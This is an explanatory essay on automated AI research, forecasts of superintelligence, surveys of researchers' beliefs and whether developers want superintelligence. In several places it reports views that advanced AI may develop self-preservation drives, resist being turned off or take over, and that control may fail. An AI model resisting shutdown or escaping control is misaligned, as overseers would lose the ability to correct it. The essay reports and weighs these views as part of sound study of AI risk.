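This is fast progress, but on the longer tasks agents still needed help or failed about two times in three. Their success also varied by kind of work, with estimated rates of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Most research projects need several kinds of work. If a project needed one task of each of these two kinds, and success at one did not affect success at the other, agents working alone would complete both about one time in five.

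OpenAI also expects bottlenecks, because as agents take over some tasks, researchers will spend more of their effort on the ones agents do worst. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced in August, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the November figures, reports the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

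The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that the pace of improvement has doubled. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

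The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Even reliable evidence that the pace of research had doubled would not establish that an explosion had begun. A company that permanently doubled its pace would do ten years' work in five, and then carry on at the same speed. In an explosion, each increase in pace would lead to another. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

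*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), by Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta, proposes instead that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, so that both improve together. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer than leaving AI to improve itself, and quicker to achieve. Their proposal partly overlaps with OpenAI's plan, in which an automated researcher would also work under supervision. The two plans would diverge when human involvement began to slow the work down. Weston and Foerster would then try to make the people better at research, whereas a company racing its competitors would be tempted to do without them.

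### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad made a systematic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, which he considers an extraordinary assumption that its defenders have not supported with strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

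- *Ideas get harder to find.* Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later advance takes more work.
- *Bottlenecks.* When progress needs several things at once, the slowest one sets the pace.
- *Physical limits.* Engineers cannot go on shrinking circuits or adding power stations indefinitely.
- *Poor returns on computing power.* Exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady, linear gains in what computers can do.

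The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training more people takes years, but a company could probably start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about fifteen months a company could run 18 times as many for the same cost.

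This is a good reply for the thinking part of AI research. But the research also needs computers for experiments, and these experiments compete with the artificial researchers for the same machines. The difficulty of finding new ideas might also rise faster if millions of researchers were looking for them. In the formula above, more researchers lower *f* and harder problems raise it, and nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether *f* is above or below 1.

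METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence against Thorstad, though the finding covers only one company and one year. He is right about physical limits, and Genewein and colleagues agree that growth must eventually level off, but this matters less if it levels off far above the human level.

A linear improvement can still have a dramatic effect when it carries a system past the people it competes with, so the point about linear gains is weaker than it looks. Chess programs improved fairly steadily for decades while computers improved exponentially, and those steady gains were enough to take the programs past the world champion.

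Thorstad's objections therefore count most against superintelligence in the strong sense, if it is supposed to arrive through a long period of accelerating growth. They count much less against the limited sense, because two or three years of rapid progress might produce a million systems as good as the best human experts before running into all the limits he describes.

### Researchers who have changed their minds

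The evidence about AI research has changed some forecasts. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the revisions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, greatly shortened its timelines. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is also a recent revision. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and notes that many sceptics remain.

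These forecasters were largely reacting to the same METR assessment, so their revisions are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz suspects that many were belatedly accepting what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months. Epoch AI, a research group, has contrary evidence from InnovationEval, a test it built to find out whether AI can yet automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives the early answer as "No".

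That result is compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of research without being able to do all of it. The forecasters also define success differently. The AI Futures Project distinguishes a "superhuman AI researcher", which is good only at AI research, from an AI that beats top experts at all office work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second. Someone who doubts this could accept his forecast for 2027 and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

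### Which steps are common ground

Developers and their critics largely agree about the early steps. Few think that enlarging today's models would be enough without any other changes, and most want systems that keep learning and plan more reliably. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all report that AI already speeds up AI research. It is also widely accepted that AI able to replace human researchers would matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, argues that such AI would probably drive very rapid technological development.

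Researchers' agreement ends at about the point where AI systems would carry out AI research without people. They disagree about whether improved language models can get that far or someone must first invent a replacement, and about whether progress would then speed up or slow down. These questions are connected because, if LeCun is right about what language models lack, OpenAI could automate every task its researchers do now and still be improving the wrong kind of system, only more efficiently. Or its automated researchers might invent the replacement, and then it would matter much less who had been right about language models.

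Safety is another difficulty, and the companies have raised concerns similar to those of their critics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

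Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the things that could delay ASI, but think competition between companies and countries may override it. Restricting some models can also fall short because others use the computing power this frees. In August 2026, after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, their use of computing power in the training work the company analysed fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of that reduction. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough, and admits that it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

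## What surveys and conferences show about researchers' beliefs

Most of the people quoted so far are executives, campaigners or famous scientists, and their views may not be typical. Surveys reach more ordinary researchers, but their answers may differ because they expect different outcomes or because they understand the question differently, and some may not know the term being asked about.

### Familiarity with the terms

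Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with AI safety terms. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

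Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This is a much higher standard than the median human, which Google DeepMind's definition uses. Even the million experts would fall just short of Field's standard, since each copy only equals the best scientist. Field's questions about "AGI" are therefore partly about what other people call superintelligence.

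Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives seven of them, with the share who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
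| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The top figure, 77% (78% in Field's summary), is the one most likely to be quoted and sounds like a consensus, but it includes many people who are not very worried. The 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. A person can think that a danger deserves some attention and still find most of the warnings exaggerated.

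The comparison between groups is weak evidence because the published averages are consistent with a group of only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. The groups hardly differ on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could turn it off and whether existing methods can produce AGI.

Field finds that beliefs about AI tend to cluster into two views. On the "controllable tool" view, AI is like other software, people can switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives of its own and is more like a new species. People closer to the first view wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms.

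These are clusters of opinions, and the participants may not divide into two camps. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many participants probably held some beliefs from each list.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew the term fairly well or well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's summary mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. More of the experts (47%) knew the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests, fairly well or well. Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with specialised terms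 from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical model.

Half the participants agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, a central example of instrumental convergence, though only a fifth knew that term well. Roughly three in ten or more must therefore have accepted the example without knowing the term well, so unfamiliarity with the term should not be read as rejection of the idea.

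Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of this correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, even among those who read a well-known researcher's summary of the problem. Five minutes of reading is a mild test, but it would probably have had some visible effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

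Many researchers think people's concerns about future AI come largely from misunderstanding AI research. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 671 researchers to what extent such misunderstandings explain these concerns. About 55% said almost entirely or to a large extent.

Some of Field's participants also seem to have had different AI systems in mind. One wrote that large language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another thought the top misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models. Both could be right, in which case the first participant's point does not rebut warnings about other AI systems.

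### Two milestones, decades apart

The survey by Grace and colleagues, for the research group AI Impacts, is much larger. In the autumn of 2023 they contacted everyone who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 people replied, or 15%. They asked about two milestones:

- *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
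- *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation.

In both cases, respondents were to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

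The researchers put full automation of jobs 69 years after the point when machines can do every task better than people. The two dates ought to be close together, and if anything the order should be reversed. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so those machines could do everything a surgeon does.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Arvind Narayanan's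 point that the work between tasks is hard to specify suggests another possibility, that people think of a job as more than the tasks they can list.

Whatever the explanation, the 69-year gap is between answers to two questions that went to different subsets of the same pool, 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations. It therefore doesn't measure how much researchers disagree with one another. The gap is also much larger than some real differences between researchers. For example, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. The format of the question made a bigger difference than that. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a date, the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away. When they named dates and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away.

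The gap also appeared in a similar 2016 survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They expected high-level machine intelligence by about 2061 and full automation of labour some 77 years later, 122 years after the survey.

Live Science introduced another confusion when it reported that the 2,778 researchers saw a 50% chance that artificial superintelligence could appear by 2047. That date was their estimate for high-level machine intelligence. The confusion is understandable, since a machine that beats people at every task would meet some published definitions of superintelligence, including Elon Musk's. But it would not meet Nick Bostrom's, which requires an intellect that *greatly* exceeds human performance.

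Grace and colleagues had asked separately about AI that is "vastly better than humans", which is closer to Bostrom's definition. The median answer was a 10% chance that it would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. So if high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2047, these researchers would typically think superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unlikely by 2049 but more likely than not by 2077.

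The two-year figure has hardly changed in over a decade. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median estimate was also 10% within two years. The median estimate for within thirty years was 75%, but 72 of the 170 respondents came from AGI conferences, whose participants were much more confident than the most-cited authors. Results can depend heavily on who attends a conference. At a 2006 Dartmouth College meeting marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those who voted said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

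The 2023 respondents expected it to take 22 years before AI was more likely than not to be able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but the proofs of 2026 came about two decades sooner. That does not show that their other dates were equally wrong, but all of these forecasts, including the 2047 date, are too old to represent what researchers believe today.

The survey is still useful because it asked, as few others have, whether researchers think they agree. Only 44% said they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, while 46% thought they disagreed a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Everyone had the same written definition, so most respondents evidently expected their colleagues to forecast a different date for the same milestone, though they may have interpreted the definition differently.

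### Where the arguments part

Multiple-choice answers seldom reveal why people disagree. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong look for the reasons in long interviews. They study the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features scientists, executives and other public figures.

They used three language models to break each guest's remarks about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two of the models worked separately and the third combined their results. Each chain has a conclusion and the premises that support it, including some unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and judgments about what is desirable. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic chains in pairs and looked for contradictions.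 A disagreement counted as a *root* if it would remain after the others were settled.

On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and 82% of the pairs from different speakers contradicted each other. Their root disagreements were of these kinds:

| Kind of disagreement | Share of roots |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
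| What is desirable | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 4% (the remainder) |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones, as a spam filter protects an inbox. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century. Koçak and colleagues find that the two disagree at root about whether abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast), whether good systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable (cause and effect), and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies when there may be no second chance (a present fact).

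The method probably undercounts disagreements about definitions, which it puts at only 4% of the total. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. A difference in definition can also look like a difference in forecast. Suppose one guest says superintelligence will arrive by 2030, meaning AI as good as the best experts in every field, and another says it will not, meaning AI far beyond all of them. Both could be right, but a model that cannot tell what each guest means could record a disagreement about forecasts.

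Some of the most common arguments on each side are also compatible. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, and ten argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The first argument is about what a superintelligence would do, and the second is about how soon anyone could build one.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of researchers either, since Fridman chooses them and many are not AI researchers. The percentages also describe pairs of arguments rather than people. Still, the low share of disagreement attributed to values is informative. Koçak and colleagues note that opposing experts who were brought together for months in a separate project were also found to disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. If that is right, evidence about how AI behaves and how fast it improves should narrow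 the dispute more than moral argument would.

### Expectations inside an AI company

The clearest recent example of people who agree about the present and disagree about the future comes from a developer. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations:

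| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | Over half |
| Say a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market.

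They also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The model gave US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median American and 17.1% for the median employee. An economy that kept growing at 17.1% would double in less than four and a half years. That would be extraordinary, but far short of the ten-billion-fold growth in energy production that one of Dario Amodei's critics imagined by 2035. The employees' answers, at least for 2030, look more like superintelligence in the limited sense than in the strong one. A different model, though, could turn the same answers into different growth rates.

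Anthropic's employees are not a representative sample of AI developers, and not all of them are researchers. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to work there, and their work may be unusually well suited to AI. But experts elsewhere also differ sharply from the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public.

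A question about a Nobel-level discovery is better than one about "superintelligence" because it is fairly specific. But employees could still answer yes while expecting different things, since one discovery would be enough. One might expect a single brilliant result in chemistry, and another a country of geniuses.

### Whether to build it

No 2026 survey of researchers appears to ask what they think superintelligence is. Several are relevant to whether anyone should build it, but none asks researchers that question directly.

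*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may well have moved towards caution since then, but it is hard to say how far, because the two surveys asked different questions and small changes of wording moved the forecast dates in Grace and colleagues' survey by decades.

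"Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want very different things. Some may want superintelligence but would like an extra year of safety tests before the next model, and others may want nobody ever to build it.

Field offered those choices separately, asking whether people should build AGI never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". There was little consensus within or between the other groups. Field defines AGI as better at research than the best human scientists, so the question is close to asking when to build superintelligence. But the sample is small, and the answers predate the events that changed many forecasts in 2026.

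Polling reported by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* found that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This result can't be extended to researchers, who disagree with the public on many other issues.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they do not ask for a slowdown.

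The signatures don't measure how widely employees share the statement's concerns, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign. Still, many people at competing companies agreed on a text that contains neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI". The statement is about the automation of AI research, which a signatory can worry about without deciding what to call the resulting system. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the leading companies will soon have AI that outdoes the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence, but others may have signed without believing anything similar.

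A better survey could use this approach. It might describe the million experts and ask researchers whether they would call the system superintelligent, when they expect it to become possible to build, what it could achieve in its first year, and whether anyone should build it. It could then repeat the questions for a single mind far beyond any human specialist. Comparing the answers would separate disagreements about what the word means from disagreements about the future.

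## The claim that developers do not actually want superintelligence

Many sceptics doubt that AI developers want superintelligence, whatever the companies announce. They usually argue from *revealed preference*, inferring what people want or believe from what they do rather than what they say. But conduct depends on what people want, believe and can do, so it seldom reveals any one of these by itself. Someone who praises opera but never buys a ticket probably doesn't like it much, but they might love it and be unable to afford it, or wrongly believe that every performance has sold out.

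The sceptical claim also covers at least four different ideas:

- *Disbelief.* Developers do not expect superintelligence, at least from anything they are building.
- *Money or power.* They want wealth or influence, and talking about superintelligence helps them get it.
- *A limited tool.* They want very capable AI that people control, and intend to stop short of superintelligence.
- *Misunderstanding.* They want what they imagine superintelligence to be, but would not want the real thing.

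The four claims do not fit together well. For example, people who don't expect superintelligence have no need to plan to stop short of it, and people who use the word only to impress investors have not misunderstood what they are building. Below, "superintelligence" has Nick Bostrom's meaning unless the strong or limited sense is specified.

### What the products show

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app similar to TikTok in which AI generates the videos, and Sam Altman said the company might soon offer erotica to adults. Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a company would not do these things if it still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy. Altman had predicted in 2021 that software would do more and more of people's work, and had more recently compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test. Newport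 concluded that OpenAI, after spending tens of billions of dollars, had finally realised that its technology was impressive but not powerful enough to transform the world by itself.

Technology leaders' forecasts have often been wrong. Elon Musk said for about ten years that fully self-driving cars were imminent, and in 2017 the investor Vinod Khosla said that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. Most people can't judge the technology for themselves, so it is reasonable for them to watch what companies do, including what they sell.

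The usual reply is that a company trying to build superintelligence would sell ordinary products anyway, because it has to pay for the attempt. By one rough estimate, the cost of training a leading model rises tenfold every two years. A company that spent only what it earned would fall behind a rival whose investors covered its losses. But most investors look at revenue, and a chief executive who promised a machine that would invent a hundred new drugs might raise less than one who promised a share of online shopping. A company that promises revenue from shopping or advertising then has to produce some, or investors will doubt its next promise.

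Ordinary products are also insurance. Suppose a company is 90% sure that superintelligence will soon make its advertising business worthless. Spending $2 billion on that business still makes sense if the business would be worth more than $20 billion in the other 10% of cases. A billion regular users would also be valuable to a company that built superintelligence if several rivals did the same within months and competition drove the price down.

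This reply makes Newport's argument much weaker, but its own weakness is that hedging can explain almost any product. Sora is harder to explain this way than most products because generating video is expensive. Newport reported that a $20 monthly subscription bought up to 50 low-resolution videos, and doubted that the app could compete with TikTok. A product that uses scarce computing power and may never make a profit is a strange way to fund research. Perhaps OpenAI hoped to learn something from the video model, or wanted a single app that did everything, but these are outsiders' guesses. The share of its computers and best researchers that OpenAI gave to Sora would be better evidence, since a hedge should be small compared with the main bet.

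Newport's argument also depends on timing. In 2025, a developer who expected superintelligence in 2035 would still have needed money to operate for the next ten years. Sora is at most evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not expect their existing models to transform the economy almost immediately.

The suggestion that developers had given up on superintelligence looks much less plausible a year later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, said it had built an automated research intern, and then revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

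Newport's view of the companies has changed too. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written that same month, he still maintains that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, but he describes them as obsessed with it. He allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have encouraged some of its recklessness. But the more he talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he thinks a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

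Newport's sources are anonymous, so readers can't check what they said. Still, he has no wish to flatter the companies, and he now rejects his earlier essay's inference from Sora that they didn't believe in superintelligence. He continues to doubt the technology, but developers can want superintelligence even if they can't build it.

### Money and power

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, thinks few people in the industry are pursuing any distant goal. In an interview first published in August 2025, he told Rogelberg (2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*) that the companies' owners pursue research for short-term profits, while researchers follow their curiosity about smaller problems, such as how to make a computer generate convincing videos.

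Hinton worked among these people for a decade, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was describing what motivates people from day to day, and they can also have a distant goal. A medical student may spend a week worrying about an anatomy exam and still want to be a doctor.

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more hostile version of the claim in the essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can reliably support themselves. O'Sullivan also argues that it lets executives present themselves as reluctant guardians of humanity and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as software that monitors warehouse workers and dismisses the slow ones.

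O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and within days he was back in charge. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company's mission had always been about profit. The episode shows that the board could not overrule the company's staff and its largest backer, but it doesn't establish why the staff supported Altman. They had shares to protect, but they may also have thought that he was more likely than the board to build AI that benefits humanity. Their threat to leave is consistent with either motive.

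Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers power a possible motive, since anyone who controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but he declines to guess whether it motivates any particular executive. In a podcast interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), he said he does not believe the warnings about superintelligence are marketing. He doubts that any other industry has tried to attract investors by saying its product might cause human extinction, and such warnings also attract regulators. He added that the people who run the AI companies took the subject seriously before they had anything to sell. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

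Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction from AI, which suggests that warning of it is not good for business. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and in 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the way AI works to the way a microwave oven works. Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI grew. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI discussed disruption to jobs but did not mention extinction.

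A cynic might accept this history but argue that Altman warned of extinction when OpenAI needed idealistic recruits and donors, then stopped once it needed customers and friendly politicians. That is possible, but it requires him to have planned unusually far ahead in 2015, and the theory covers only Altman.

In any case, the reply concerns warnings, whereas O'Sullivan's point about valuations concerns promises. An executive can, without alarming anyone, promise investors a superintelligence that cures cancer. The hedging reply depends on most investors ignoring such promises, while O'Sullivan assumes that they pay for them. Both could be partly right, because an investor who thinks superintelligence is unlikely might still pay something for the chance of it and also insist on advertising revenue.

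Developers can want superintelligence for money, just as a mountaineer who climbs Everest to become famous still wants to reach the top. The profit motive would be evidence that they don't want it only if they could earn more by talking about superintelligence than by building it, or just as much by building something less intelligent.

The second possibility is realistic. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bourgon, asked why anyone who wanted a trillion dollars would need a machine that makes every human seem like a mouse. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion without having built such a machine. But Bourgon thinks a mind as far above people as people are above ants would probably give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which a very good automated accountant would not. Someone who mainly wanted profit might therefore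 be content with superintelligence in the limited sense, or less, while someone who wanted to dominate the world would have reason to want it in the strong sense.

The word "superintelligence" became less informative in 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and some executives, including Musk and Zuckerberg, have started using the term, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An executive who now says "super intelligence" may be using the president's preferred term for existing AI, such as a chatbot.

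### A tool that stops short

The claim that developers want something less than superintelligence fits Dario Amodei best. In 2017 he suggested that people might need AI only for particular engineering tasks, and his stated reasons for working on AI also concern results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a country of geniuses in a data centre could do that, he would have no obvious need for anything more intelligent, especially as he expects diminishing returns.

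One commenter on RobertM's LessWrong post extended this idea to nearly all the heads of AI companies. The commenter thought that these executives do not deny that superintelligence in the strong sense is possible, but expect future people to deal with it, with the help of future AI. They feel responsible for the systems they are about to build, and consider it a distraction, or even irresponsible, to theorise about what comes later. According to the commenter, each executive draws the line at a different level of ability, though Musk might not draw one at all.

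According to another participant, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed in a conversation that building something massively superhuman would obviously be extremely dangerous, and said that people should therefore not do it. This is a clear statement of the view, but it is secondhand and from memory, and Hatfield-Dodds does not speak for the company.

These remarks are good evidence that some people at Anthropic would like to stop at some level of intelligence, but weaker evidence that the company will. A third participant understood Anthropic's plan as building AI that is not massively superintelligent and hoping it does safety research quickly enough to make the next systems safe. If that is right, the limited AI is a step toward something more intelligent. People who would leave superintelligence to their successors have also not decided that nobody should build it.

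Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Axios reported. Hubinger evidently thinks Anthropic needs such a plan, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superintelligence is entirely outside the company's concerns. His view does not prove that Anthropic intends to build superintelligence, since a rival's system would be dangerous too.

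Other developers have said plainly that they want to go further. Ilya Sutskever's company intends superintelligence to be its only product, Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls a self-improving ASI the final goal, and OpenAI is trying to automate its own researchers. Altman's position is less clear. When a Fox News interviewer asked him about a tool that becomes smarter than people and takes over, he replied that society already copes with tools and institutions far more capable than any one person. This makes superintelligence sound like a bigger version of something familiar, but he may have chosen the comparison to reassure a television audience.

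### Wanting it under one description

People can want a thing under one description and not under another. Suppose a woman wants to buy a quiet cottage beside a river and does not know that the river floods it every April. She wants the cottage in the sense that she will sign the contract today, but does not want it in the sense that she would tear up the contract if someone told her about the floods.

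A developer may want a mind that can cure every disease but not one that nobody can control. If Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right about what today's methods would produce, both descriptions fit the same machine, and the developer would be working hard to build something he or she does not want.

Some people in the industry describe a change of this kind in themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He seems to think that people can agree a danger exists, and repeat the warnings for years, without taking them in. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race towards systems that might be impossible to control.

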